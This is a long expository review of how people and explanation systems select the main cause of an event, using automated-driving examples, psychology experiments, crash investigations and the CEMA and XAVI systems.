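If a passenger asks why the car stopped, "to let the pedestrians cross" and "because there were pedestrians" may answer different questions. "Why" can mean "what for?" or "how did this come about?", and people settle on one meaning without noticing the choice. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, showed 100 people "why" questions and asked what the speaker really wanted to know. For questions about man-made objects, such as why a baking tool has holes, participants chose the purpose 95% of the time. For questions about natural things, such as pointed rocks, they chose how the thing came about 87% of the time. Another 100 people showed a similar pattern when they picked which question they would rather have answered.

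A car is a man-made object, so people may tend to hear "why did it stop?" as a question about purpose. An answer that gives the purpose would then score well because it fits the question, whether or not people regard the purpose as the strongest cause. However, Joo and colleagues asked about lasting features of objects. A sudden stop is an event, so people may look for something that set it off. McClure, Hilton and colleagues (2001) report in *When people explain difficult actions, is the causal question how or why?* that earlier research found that the framing of a question also affects whether people choose goals or preconditions to explain human actions.

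The immediate goals in these scenes also depend on events. The blue car has the goal of letting pedestrians cross only because there are pedestrians. If it forms that goal whenever pedestrians are waiting, and never otherwise, the goal and the pedestrians always occur together, so neither formula could rank one above the other. The explanation "to let the pedestrians cross" mentions both briefly, which may be part of its appeal.

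Explaining an action by its goal therefore still requires someone to select a cause, for example by deciding whether the car slowed "to let the pedestrians cross" or "to see round the building". The formulas, or something like them, may describe how people make that choice. According to the driving studies, people also like to hear how the chosen event mattered to what the car was doing.

Citing a broader goal avoids the choice but gives much less information. "It stopped for safety" is true of nearly every stop, including one in which the software has mistaken a shadow for a person. Goals are attractive as causes because they are stable across circumstances, but that stability also makes them poor at showing what was different in a particular case. Gyevnar and colleagues add that a phrase like "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" encourages people to see the car as human, and that a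 company could use such language after a crash to draw attention away from its designers.

### One cause or several

The raters in Study 2 gave higher quality and trust scores to explanations that mentioned more causes. If people want the main cause, extra causes should leave those scores unchanged or even lower them.

Part of this preference may come from how the study measured quality. Two of the three ratings in the score were for completeness and sufficient detail, and an explanation with three causes will usually do better on both than one with a single cause. Satisfaction was closely correlated with these ratings, so it probably rose too, but participants gave all the ratings together and may not have separated them carefully.

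The preference for texts that list more causes could also be partly a preference for explanations that look as if someone took trouble over them. Scores rose with every measure of length and complexity that the researchers tried, and texts that list more causes tend to be longer. The model that linked the number of causes to quality controlled for the request and the other features that raters had judged, but not for the number of words. Length can't fully explain the scores, because counterfactual texts were the longest on average, at about 25 words, and scored lowest. Extra words also raised scores less for counterfactual texts than for the other two kinds.

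The scenes were also suited to explanations with several causes. In the blocked-corner scene, the car slows, turns, stops and sets off again. The highly rated answer about influences gave one cause for the slowing and another for the stop, so each of these actions had a single cause. Someone who prefers this answer to "there were pedestrians" may still want only the main cause of each action. To test this, researchers would need to show a single action, such as one lane change, and compare explanations of similar length that give one, two or three of its causes.

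Even if people want several causes for one action, they don't want all of them. Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) observe that someone might accept an explanation of a soggy piecrust that mentions the baking method, but would reject one that mentions the big bang. The driving study did not offer participants a list of everything that had affected the car. Its results are compatible with people ranking the causes, as the urn experiments suggest, and being glad to hear the top two or three. The results do count against a system that always gives only the first.

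It is harder to say how many causes a passenger can use. Gyevnar and colleagues measured only how people felt about the explanations, and left open whether purposeful ones help anyone predict what a car will do next. The raters also had time to read and compare 13 texts about a scene they had watched on a screen, while a passenger may have a few seconds between manoeuvres. Byrne reports that people's preference for simple causal explanations differs between predicting an effect and diagnosing its cause. A passenger wondering whether the car will brake again might therefore want a different number of causes for the same stop than an engineer looking for a fault.

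## The view that the main cause depends on what the explanation is for

A passenger and an engineer who want different things from an explanation could name different main causes of the same stop, and both could be right. Perhaps no contributing cause is the main one until someone asks about the event for a particular purpose. John Stuart Mill came close to this view in *A System of Logic* (1843). When a man dies after eating a dish, people say the dish killed him, but his death also depended on his constitution and health. Mill thought the real cause was all of these conditions together, and he called people's choice among them "capricious".

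The philosopher David Lewis was just as dismissive in 1973. He wanted to analyse what makes one event a cause of another, and wrote that he had nothing to say about the "invidious discrimination" by which people call one of several causes *the* cause. Woodward, who quotes this remark, finds two claims behind it. The first is that some notion of causation treats all contributing causes alike. The second is that people's choices among these causes are too unsystematic to deserve a theory. The experiments with pens, urns and motion detectors count only against the second claim.

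Woodward thinks that people who select a cause are answering a further question about it, and that once we know the question, the answer can be objectively right or wrong. When an engineer names the gap in Case A because she can change it, her answer is right, even though nothing makes the gap important in itself.

### "Why this rather than that?"

Sometimes the wording of a question alone determines which cause to name. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of social science research on explanation, quotes Hesslow's remark that "what are being selected are essentially questions". On this view, people first choose a question, and the choice of cause follows from it.

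A contrastive question asks why one thing happened rather than another. In 1990, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the rule that the answer should name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart when the alternative happens. In Case B, a passenger might ask why the vehicle braked rather than driving on. The van and the ball both satisfy Lipton's rule, because a vehicle that drives on has neither in front of it.

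Now suppose the passenger asks why the vehicle braked rather than swerved. The van and the ball no longer explain the choice, since they would have been equally good reasons to swerve. If the vehicle swerves around obstructions when the next lane is free, and a cyclist was in that lane, the answer is the cyclist. The original model of Case B has no cyclist, and its only outcomes are braking and not braking, so neither formula could have produced the right answer from it, whatever the value of $s$.

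The ball can be the main cause under a different contrast. If the ball appeared so late that the vehicle had to brake hard, the ball explains why the vehicle braked hard rather than gently, even though the van alone would have made it stop.

People often leave the contrast unstated. In an example from Harding and colleagues, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", a speaker can stress "Adam" to ask why he, rather than someone else, ate the apple, or stress "apple" to ask why he ate that rather than something else. A vehicle that receives the question as text doesn't get the stress, so it has to guess the contrast. Knowing the contrast also doesn't always settle which cause is the main one. For example, when the alternative is driving on, the contrast doesn't decide between the van and the ball.

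The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is a form of conversation, so a speaker should also consider what the listener already knows. Miller's review describes an experiment in which participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to another person and tended to cite whichever kind of information that person lacked. By the same reasoning, a passenger who can see the van but not the ball behind it learns more from hearing about the ball.

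### What the listener will do with the answer

Harding and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. They assume that the listener has to choose an action $a$, and that each action brings some reward $R(a)$ in the situation as it really is. An explanation $m$ is good to the extent that it leads the listener to better actions:

$$\text{goodness}(m)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid m)\,R(a)-\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid m)$ is the probability that the listener chooses $a$ after hearing the explanation, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability without it. The speaker must still name a contributing cause, so she compares usefulness only among true explanations. She may also subtract a penalty for length, so she sometimes names one cause when naming two would be slightly more useful.

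The main example is a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks why the house caught fire. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not how fires start. He thinks it equally likely that the fire depended on the thatch alone, on the drought alone, on both together, or on either one. Keeping his roof is worth 1 to him if only drought matters and −1 otherwise, while replacing it is worth 0.

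Before Bob hears an answer, keeping the roof has an expected value of −0.5. The fire actually needed both the thatch and the drought, so Alice can truthfully cite either. If she cites the thatch, Bob can rule out the one possibility in which his roof is safe, and the value of keeping it falls to −1. If she cites the drought, he can rule out the possibility that only thatch matters, and the value rises to −0.33. Each answer eliminates one possibility, so the two are equally informative. But citing the drought makes keeping the roof, which is a bad decision, look slightly better than before.

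The formula can also explain why experts disagree about a crash. Harding and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to the brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. They say that all four describe parts of the same causal model, and that readers guess from each profession who the listener is. If the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, an answer about internal injuries would be unhelpful, although her profession would be the same.

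### Changing the listener's purpose

If the purpose of an explanation affects which cause people select, they should name a different cause when the listener's task changes. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues tested this with 590 participants and an imaginary game show. A blue switch came on 80% of the time and an orange switch 20% of the time. Each participant played one game that required both switches to be on and another in which either was enough. The switches won the team a point for some participants and lost it a point for others.

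In the first round, both switches came on. A teammate, who knew the rule but not how often each switch came on, then asked why the team had won or lost the point. Participants could name the blue switch, name the orange switch, or say that both explanations were equally good. They knew that the teammate would adjust one switch before the next round. Depending on the condition, the teammate could set a switch fully on or off, shift its probability of coming on by 20 percentage points, or set that probability to 90% (10% if the team wanted to avoid losing a point).

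The table gives the best switch for the teammate to adjust. "Rare" is the orange switch and "common" is the blue one.

| Rule and goal | Fully on or off | Shift by 20 points | Set to 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches needed, win a point | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| Both switches needed, avoid a loss | Either | Rare | Common |
| Either switch enough, win a point | Either | Common | Rare |
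| Either switch enough, avoid a loss | Common | Common | Common |

In eight of the twelve cells, the best switch is also the one people usually select as the main cause, which is the rare switch for joint causes and the common switch for alternative causes. The last column contains two exceptions. In one of them, the point is lost only if both switches come on, and the teammate can reduce one switch's probability to 10%. Reducing the orange switch from 20% leaves a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 that both come on, while reducing the blue switch from 80% leaves only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A helpful speaker should therefore name the common blue switch, although people usually select the rare one for joint causes.

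Kirfel and colleagues conclude that people like explanations that point to the best intervention. Across all conditions, participants' choices correlated at 0.61 with a model in which speakers care only about usefulness, and at 0.47 with one in which speakers care only about accuracy and so treat the two switches alike. The advantage is modest, and the experiment made the listener's purpose unusually obvious, because participants had just practised adjusting a switch. Still, it varied that purpose directly, which earlier experiments on selection had not done.

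### What listeners infer from the cause they hear

Listeners can also infer facts about a situation from the cause someone names. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school. You know she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but have forgotten which is which. When she says she got in because she passed anatomy, you will probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

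Their first experiment tested this kind of guess with 154 participants, after excluding 56 who failed checks. Some participants saw animated balls and barriers like those in Gerstenberg and Icard's experiment, and others saw a version of the motion-detector story. Everyone first chose which of two causes better explained the outcome. They then saw a similar scene without learning which barrier usually stopped balls or which person had broken the rule. They were told which cause a man called Ben had named, and rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was the abnormal one.

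The average was 85 when the outcome had required both causes and 41 when either cause would have been enough. These answers closely matched participants' own explanations, in which 89% had named the abnormal cause when both causes were required and 32% when either was enough.

The second experiment, with 143 participants, reversed the problem. Participants knew which cause was abnormal but not whether the outcome had required both. They rated the likelihood that both causes were needed at 74 out of 100 when Ben named the abnormal cause, and at 27 when he named the normal one.

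Kirfel and colleagues compare these answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In this experiment, 87% of participants had themselves named the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary, and 33% when either was enough. Someone who starts out undecided and hears the abnormal cause should therefore believe that both were necessary with probability 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725, which is very close to what participants answered. For someone who hears the normal cause, the paper gives this probability as 0.275 and concludes that the two inferences should be equally strong. But the rule actually gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) = 0.16. Participants who heard the normal cause were less confident in their inference than they should have been, so the answers closely match Bayes' rule only for the abnormal cause.

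These inferences mean that a true explanation can mislead. For example, the vehicle in Case B might tell a passenger that it braked because of the ball. The passenger knows that vans often stand on that road and that balls rarely roll into it, but doesn't know the braking rule. A passenger who reasons like the participants will infer that the vehicle brakes only when a van and a ball are *both* in front of it. This is false, and would alarm anyone about to meet a van on its own. If the vehicle had named the van instead, the same passenger would have inferred the correct rule.

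*Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations* shows that being told the main causes of an outcome can help people learn a rule. Participants tried to work out which combinations of balls from several urns won a game. Those who also heard which draws people had judged to be the main causes came significantly closer to the rule than those who only saw the results. They also did better than participants who received other explanations of which draws were causally relevant. A vehicle could likewise teach its passengers how it drives, provided it selects causes as people do.

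People also choose causes in ways that the two formulas don't predict. Droop, Quillien and Bramley, in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, asked 284 people to explain outcomes with partly hidden causes. In one story, a chef in a cookery contest could complete a main course and a dessert, and the judges had to like a completed dish for it to count. Participants saw which dishes the chef completed but had to infer what the judges liked. They named a hidden cause 61% of the time, more often than a model built on the average-effect formula predicted. A version of the model without causal selection fitted their choices better, with a correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.74.

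Droop and colleagues suggest that people name hidden causes to spare the listener the work of inferring them. The experiment had no listeners, so this is still a guess. If it is right, a good explanation of braking might mention the pedestrian the vehicle's radar detected behind the van and leave out the van, which everyone on board can see.

### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Engineers who investigate a failure may want to reproduce it so that they can study it, or they may want to find the smallest change that would have prevented it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines these two aims formally.

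The running example is a simulated car that steers itself along a track and hits an obstacle. The researchers treat the neural network that controls the car as a black box, and learn about it only by removing obstacles and rerunning the simulation.

- A *sufficient explanation* is a smallest possible set of obstacles that still produces the crash when the rest of the track is empty. "Smallest possible" here means that leaving out any member of the set would stop it from working.
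- A *necessary explanation* is a smallest possible set of obstacles whose removal from the original track changes the outcome.

In the example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 1 or only obstacle 3 therefore leaves a set that still causes the crash, but removing both changes the outcome. This makes {1, 3} a necessary explanation, although these two obstacles alone on the track would not cause the crash. An engineer who asked how to avoid the crash and was given {3, 5, 6} might remove obstacle 3 and see the car crash again.

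Obstacle 5 belongs to both sufficient sets, but this does not guarantee that removing it would prevent the crash. With a neural network, there may be other sufficient sets, and an extra obstacle, even one that seems irrelevant, may cause the car to steer clear of trouble. (Removing obstacle 6 also prevents this crash, but Yaacov and colleagues set that answer aside as uninteresting.) The definition counts the crash as avoided if the car no longer fails in the same way, even if it hits a different obstacle.

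Checking every combination of obstacles takes too long when there are many of them, so the researchers first rank the obstacles by their degree of responsibility. Hana Chockler, one of the paper's authors, introduced this measure with Joseph Halpern in 2004. In the version used here, the responsibility of a factor $x$ is

$$\text{responsibility}(x)=\frac{1}{\text{size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains } x}$$

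and 0 if no necessary explanation contains it. The standard illustration is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1, because one changed vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, six voters would have to switch, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of 1/2. Ranking obstacles this way reduced the number of simulation runs in every setting the researchers tried, though the saving ranged from large (161 runs instead of 442) to slight (324 instead of 340).

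The same definitions apply to the two driving cases:

| | Sufficient explanations | Necessary explanations | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: slowing and gap | Both together | Either one | 1 each |
| Case B: van and ball | Either one | Both together | 1/2 each |

An engineer needs both a slowing car and a gap to reproduce the lane change in Case A on a test track, but removing either one would have prevented the lane change. In Case B, either a van or a ball is enough to reproduce the braking, but preventing it requires removing both.

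Neither purpose produces a single main cause. The measure ignores how often causes occur, so the causes within each case always have equal responsibility. Its values differ between Case A and Case B, but not between the slowing and the gap. Most people do distinguish between causes like these, so degree of responsibility can't fully explain how they select the main cause. The ties may be useful to an engineer, since they show that several repairs would work and that the choice can depend on other considerations, such as cost.

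### How crash investigators name causes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and gave each one a "critical reason", a category defined for the investigation. This is roughly the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, and often the last failure in the chain. In a 2015 summary, the agency reported assigning the critical reason to a driver in about 94% of crashes.

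The agency warned readers in the same summary not to take the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding that the driver was at fault. But people have often cited the figure as the share of crashes caused by human error, and even as the share that automated vehicles would prevent. A rule that favours the last failure will tend to select the driver, because the road and the vehicle were there long before the final seconds. It doesn't establish that changing the driver was the only or best way to avoid the crash. In Hanson's example, the critical reason might be the driver's negligence even if trimming the shrubbery would have saved the victim.

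The National Transportation Safety Board investigates relatively few crashes in depth and separates a "probable cause" from contributing factors. In March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the probable cause was the failure of the operator in the driver's seat to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the state's insufficient oversight of testing.

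The software appears in neither list by name. Elsewhere, the board found that the system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. A programmer would probably start with that failure. The board exists to recommend safety improvements, not to assign liability, and a company or a regulator could change most of the contributing factors it listed. That purpose explains its choice of probable cause less well, since the operator's inattention was partly a result of the weak oversight. The choice looks more like the one that norm-based accounts predict, because the operator had broken a clear rule.

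### Agreement without a stated purpose

People largely agree on main causes even when they are given no purpose for the explanation, which is the strongest objection to the view that the main cause depends on purpose. Participants in *Inference From Explanation* had no information about how the answer would be used, yet almost nine in ten chose the abnormal cause when the outcome required both causes. If selection depended on the listener's needs, participants should have disagreed or asked for more information.

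The agreement is weaker for alternative causes, where about two thirds of participants chose the normal one. In the second experiment, 80 of the 143 participants switched from the abnormal cause to the normal one, as the formulas predict, while 44 chose the abnormal cause both times. Even so, these proportions are far from what we would expect if people chose arbitrarily.

Harding and colleagues answer that a speaker who doesn't know the listener's purpose assumes a default one. She imagines the listener playing what they call a manipulation game. The listener picks one factor, the circumstances are then set at random, and the listener wins if changing that factor would change the outcome. In Case A, the listener wins eight times in ten by picking the slowing, which works whenever the left lane has a gap, and one time in ten by picking the gap. In Case B, the listener wins nine times in ten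 by picking the van and five times in ten by picking the ball. A speaker who assumes this default therefore selects the slowing and the van, as both formulas do. The probability of winning equals the average effect from the average-effect model with $s = 0$, before the scaling by standard deviations.

Woodward reports a related argument that the usual choice (the slowing in Case A, the van in Case B) is never the worse factor to act on, whether the listener wants to produce the outcome or prevent it. In Case A, making the car ahead slow is the better way to produce lane changes, and removing either factor prevents them. In Case B, either factor is enough to make the vehicle brake, but keeping vans away prevents more braking than keeping balls away.

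This argument assumes that the listener can add or remove a cause completely. The switch game shows that the best choice can reverse when the listener can only make a cause more or less likely. The argument also assumes that all causes are equally easy to change, but Woodward points out that lightning and lit matches are both rare, and people can easily light a match but can't produce lightning at will. It is still an open question whether people consider how hard a cause is to change when they select the main one.

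If everyone shares a default purpose and nobody states it, their choices of main cause are hard to tell apart from choices made without a purpose. The two ideas make different predictions only when someone states another purpose, and the switch game is so far the most direct evidence that people then adjust their choice. The default is probably good enough for a passenger who asks why the car moved over. But an engineer or a crash investigator usually has a known purpose, and a system that gives them the passenger's answer could leave out the one factor they can change.

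## Selecting a cause by simulating what else could have happened

Both formulas for selecting a main cause start from imagined alternatives to what happened. An automated vehicle can produce these alternatives itself if its software plans by simulating how the next few seconds might go. Gyevnar and colleagues built an explanation system, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), on this idea. It selects causes with a method based on Quillien and Lucas's average-effect model.

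CEMA uses a program that can simulate different ways a traffic scene could unfold, rather than a fixed causal model like the ones for Cases A and B. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that a model covering every factor in traffic would become too large and would have to be recomputed as the scene changed. For driving, they used a planner called IGP2, which estimates where each nearby vehicle is heading and which path it will take. IGP2 then simulates different sequences of moves for the ego vehicle, such as carrying on, changing lane, taking an exit or stopping, and chooses the sequence with the best expected reward. The reward depends on how long the vehicle takes to reach its destination, how hard it accelerates or swerves, whether it collides with anything, and whether it arrives.

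### From a question to two rankings

Suppose a passenger asks why the vehicle changed lane. CEMA answers in five steps.

1. It rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change.
2. It plays the scene forward 100 times. In each run it draws a destination and path for every other vehicle at random, using the planner's predictions, and lets the planner decide what the ego vehicle does.
3. It marks each run with $y=1$ if the lane change happens again and $y=0$ if it doesn't. It also records each part of the reward.
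4. It ranks the behaviour of the vehicles by how well it predicts $y$.
5. It ranks the ego vehicle's goals by how much each part of the reward differs between the runs with the lane change and the runs without it.

For the fourth step, CEMA describes each vehicle's movement with yes-or-no features. Some record whether the vehicle sped up, slowed down or stopped, and whether it was faster or slower than the ego vehicle. Others record its main manoeuvre, such as a right turn. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of the lane change from these features:

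$$P(y=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\cdots)}}$$

Each $x_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ is large and positive if the lane change is much more likely with the feature than without it, when the other features stay the same. CEMA treats the features with the largest weights as the most important events.

The fifth step needs only a subtraction. For each part $c$ of the reward, CEMA computes

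$$d_c=\text{average of } r_c \text{ when } y=1\;-\;\text{average of } r_c \text{ when } y=0$$

and sorts the results by size, ignoring the sign.

The two rankings use separate sets of simulations. To rank goals, CEMA rewinds to just before the lane change, because the reward depends only on what the ego vehicle does from then on. To rank events, it rewinds further, to the start of the ego vehicle's previous action. It also analyses what happened before the lane change separately from what happened during and after it. Otherwise, a behaviour that encouraged the lane change at one time and discouraged it at another could have an average effect of zero.

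In the experiments, CEMA discarded everything more than five seconds old. This excludes irrelevant events, but also earlier causes, such as a missed turn half a minute before.

### The lane-change scene

In the main test scene, the ego vehicle drives in the right-hand lane towards a junction. Another car, vehicle 1, is ahead in the left lane and initially faster. It moves into the right lane in front of the ego vehicle and begins to slow down. Both actions make sense if vehicle 1 plans to turn right at the junction, so the ego vehicle changes to the left lane to avoid getting stuck behind it.

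A passenger sees the planned lane change on a screen and asks the reason for it. Across the simulated runs, time to the destination differs more than any other part of the reward, so CEMA answers that changing lanes will get the vehicle to its goal sooner. The passenger asks why, and CEMA uses its ranking of events to reply that vehicle 1 will be slower than the ego vehicle. When the passenger asks why again, CEMA uses the same ranking to reply that vehicle 1 will slow down and turn right. The passenger then asks what would have happened if vehicle 1 had stayed in the left lane. CEMA finds simulated runs in which it did and answers that the ego vehicle would have gone straight.

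The analysis of the period before the lane change also gives high weight to vehicle 1 cutting in. Both this and vehicle 1 slowing down are plausible answers to the passenger's first question, and a single number for vehicle 1 would not have distinguished between them.

CEMA can also answer contrastive questions, such as why the vehicle isn't going straight. It compares runs in which the vehicle goes straight with runs in which it takes the action it actually took. In this scene, the answers are consistent with those to the direct question. CEMA doesn't interpret the passenger's words, so the researchers coded each question by hand, including the action it was about. A rule-based program then turned the selected causes into sentences.

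### Departures from the human model

The average-effect model changes one factor at a time in each imagined situation and keeps everything the factor doesn't influence the same. CEMA lets all other vehicles vary at once and uses regression to separate their effects. This works somewhat like an experiment because CEMA draws the behaviour of different vehicles at random. It works less well for features of the same vehicle. If vehicle 1 slows down in nearly every run in which it turns right, the regression has little basis for separating the effect of slowing from that of turning.

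The ego vehicle can also influence some of the features. For example, changing lanes lets it keep its speed, which partly determines whether vehicle 1 is "slower than us" afterward. The regression could therefore give this feature extra weight for being a result of the action. The average-effect model would not, because it counts only the cause's effect on the outcome.

How common a cause is also affects regression weights differently. In 100 drives where the events of Case A occur exactly as often as their probabilities imply, the ego vehicle changes lane in 8, the only ones with both a slowing car and a gap. Logistic regression needs a penalty on large weights because the two events together predict the lane change perfectly, and the weights would otherwise grow without limit. With a common penalty, half the sum of the squared weights, the slowing gets a weight of 3.2 and the gap 0.9. The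 slowing is therefore the main cause, as in both human formulas.

With 10,000 drives and the same penalty, the weights are 10.3 and 7.1. As the number of drives rises, their ratio approaches 1, because the two events have the same position in the rule. The preference for the rarer cause therefore comes partly from having little data. In the human formulas, the preference remains no matter how many alternatives a person imagines.

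CEMA has no equivalent of $s$, the parameter that keeps imagined alternatives close to what happened. It stays close to the facts by starting each run from a real moment a few seconds earlier. It also has a smoothing parameter, $\alpha$, which makes sure that the simulations include unlikely behaviour. If the planner gives an option the probability $p$, and there are $d$ options, the smoothed probability is

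$$\frac{p+\alpha}{1+d\alpha}$$

Raising $s$ makes the simulated alternatives more like what happened, while raising $\alpha$ makes the options closer to equally likely. Suppose the car ahead had a 0.1 chance of slowing and did slow. With $s=0.73$, people would imagine it slowing 76% of the time. With two options and $\alpha=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, CEMA would simulate it slowing 17% of the time, whether or not it had actually slowed.

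CEMA selects a main goal and a main event but does not compare the two. It scores the goal of saving time by a difference in average travel time and vehicle 1's slowing by a regression weight. These are on different scales, so CEMA has no basis for saying which was more of a cause. In the lane-change conversation, the passenger hears the goal first and has to ask again to hear about the other car. People in the driving studies liked both kinds of explanation, so this may be a sensible way to talk to a passenger, but the average-effect model does not justify the order.

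CEMA ranks goals by comparing the raw differences without dividing by a standard deviation, so the order can depend on the units or weights that the designers gave to time, acceleration and collisions.

### Four scenes and many irrelevant cars

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenes that the developers of IGP2 had explained in writing. One is the lane change. In the others, the ego vehicle turns right at a junction while another car waits to turn left, enters a roundabout as another car prepares to leave it, and joins a queue through a gap that another driver leaves open. In each scene, CEMA's highest-ranked causes agreed with the developers' explanation. For the queue, CEMA ranked the other driver's stop highest and also identified the stationary car at the front. The gap would have closed if that car had moved off.

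This is good evidence that CEMA finds sensible causes, but weaker evidence that it ranks them correctly, because the experts wrote short accounts of each scene and did not rank or rate the causes. The experts had also designed the planner, and two of them co-wrote the CEMA paper.

The researchers then added traffic that had no influence on the ego vehicle. They gave the lane-change scene two more lanes and raised the number of vehicles to 20, which produced 180 features. CEMA still ranked the same causes highest, and it did the same in the junction and queue scenes with 16 vehicles each.

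CEMA was also tested with as few as five simulated runs, and each sample size was repeated 50 times. It identified the right causes even from small samples, and the weights grew as the number of runs increased.

To test the effect of poor predictions, they raised $\alpha$ in steps from 0 to about 32, at which point every path the planner considers for a vehicle is almost equally likely. The weights fluctuated around the same values. Engineers would welcome this stability, since no planner predicts other drivers perfectly. But people's choice of main cause does depend on probabilities, and in the urn games it could reverse when only the contents of the urns changed. A score that hardly responds to probabilities could miss such a reversal. The four scenes can't show whether CEMA would miss one, because each has a fairly obvious cause that should rank first at almost any probability.

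### What 200 people thought of the explanations

The user study compared CEMA's explanations with human explanations from the HEADD dataset. Annotators had graded the human explanations from 1 to 5 for relevance, language and clarity. For each scene, the researchers randomly picked 25 of those graded 4 or 5, corrected obvious typing errors, and added five explanations by CEMA. Each of the 200 participants watched two scenes and, for each scene, rated from 1 to 5 how well ten explanations explained the ego vehicle's actions. For about half the participants, CEMA's explanations appeared in bold, with a note that the vehicle had generated them.

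The statistical model gives these average ratings for people with no experience of automated vehicles:

| | CEMA's explanations labelled | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA | 3.31 | 3.09 |
| Human | 3.15 | 3.10 |

When a label told participants which explanations CEMA had written, the human explanations scored 0.16 lower than CEMA's (standard error 0.08), a borderline difference. Across both conditions, the test found no reliable difference between CEMA and people ($p=0.21$). Removing the label lowered CEMA's rating by 0.22 (standard error 0.08), and without it CEMA and the human writers practically tied. The 0.22 describes the fall in CEMA's own rating, but Gyevnar and colleagues interpret it as a disadvantage for the human explanations and conclude that CEMA did significantly better without the label.

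Tying with human explanations that had passed a quality check is still a good result for an automatic system, since CEMA was not competing with the vague or empty answers that many people give. But the new raters were much less impressed with the human explanations than the annotators had been. In the lane-change scene, ten of the 30 explanations scored below 3, and at most five of those were CEMA's. Matching the human explanations therefore meant scoring about 3.1 out of 5 from raters who had not been told where the ego vehicle was going.

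The study also measured trust, with nine statements such as "the decisions of self-driving cars are predictable". Participants who answered after reading the explanations gave ratings 0.11 higher than those who answered before (standard error 0.05). The statement about predictability rose most, from 3.10 to 3.33. Everyone read a mixture of CEMA's explanations and human ones, so the increase can't be attributed to CEMA's alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations one point higher also rated their trust in automated vehicles 0.35 higher, while the figure for human explanations was 0.12 and not reliable. But liking the explanations may not have caused the trust, since people who already trusted these vehicles may have given higher ratings to explanations that seemed to come from one.

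More trust isn't always better. Gyevnar (2024), in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, writes that CEMA still needs to give explanations that help people trust the system as much as its abilities warrant.

Participants in these tests rated complete sentences rather than ranking the causes, so a high score could reflect clear wording, a sensible goal or a well-chosen event. Someone might like "vehicle 1 is slowing down" and still think that cutting in was the main cause. To test the selection itself, researchers would need to show people the scene, list the events that CEMA evaluated, and ask how much each one caused the lane change. They could then compare the ratings with CEMA's weights and with the scores from the two human formulas. Without such a test, the evidence linking CEMA to human causal selection is its resemblance to a model that fits people's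 judgments about urns and elections.

### The 2022 predecessor

CEMA replaced XAVI, an earlier system that explained the same planner differently. XAVI recorded everything the planner had tried while choosing its moves and turned the record into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022, *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*). The passenger had to name an alternative action, and XAVI described what would have followed from it and why. In the lane-change scene, XAVI explained that the vehicle would probably have reached its goal more slowly by going straight, because vehicle 1 "probably changes right then exits right".

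XAVI's designers could set how many causes and effects each explanation included. With one of each, the explanation contained the most important part of the experts' account. Longer explanations added that a second car was also leaving the road, or that the ride would have been less smooth. Gyevnar and colleagues thought the extra detail made explanations more informative and harder to follow, but they did not test this with participants.

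To choose the cause, XAVI compared the planner's overall mix of plans, $p(\omega)$, with its mix when another vehicle had a particular destination $g$ and path $s$:

$$D=\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)\log_2\frac{p(\omega)}{p(\omega\mid g,s)}$$

XAVI ranks the behaviour with the *smallest* difference, $D$, first. Suppose the planner changes lane in 90% of the runs where vehicle 1 turns right and in 15% of the others. If vehicle 1 turns right in 60% of all runs, $D$ is 0.45 for turning right and 0.77 for going straight on, so XAVI selects the right turn. If vehicle 1 turns right in only 10% of runs, $D$ is 1.84 for turning right and 0.03 for going straight on, so XAVI selects going straight on. The measure therefore tends to favour the behaviour the planner predicted as more likely, whereas people prefer the less usual of two joint causes.

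The measure also fails when the planner predicts only one path for a vehicle, because $D$ is then zero whether or not the vehicle mattered. The researchers suggested removing each vehicle in turn and planning again, which would be more reliable but might take a lot of computation.

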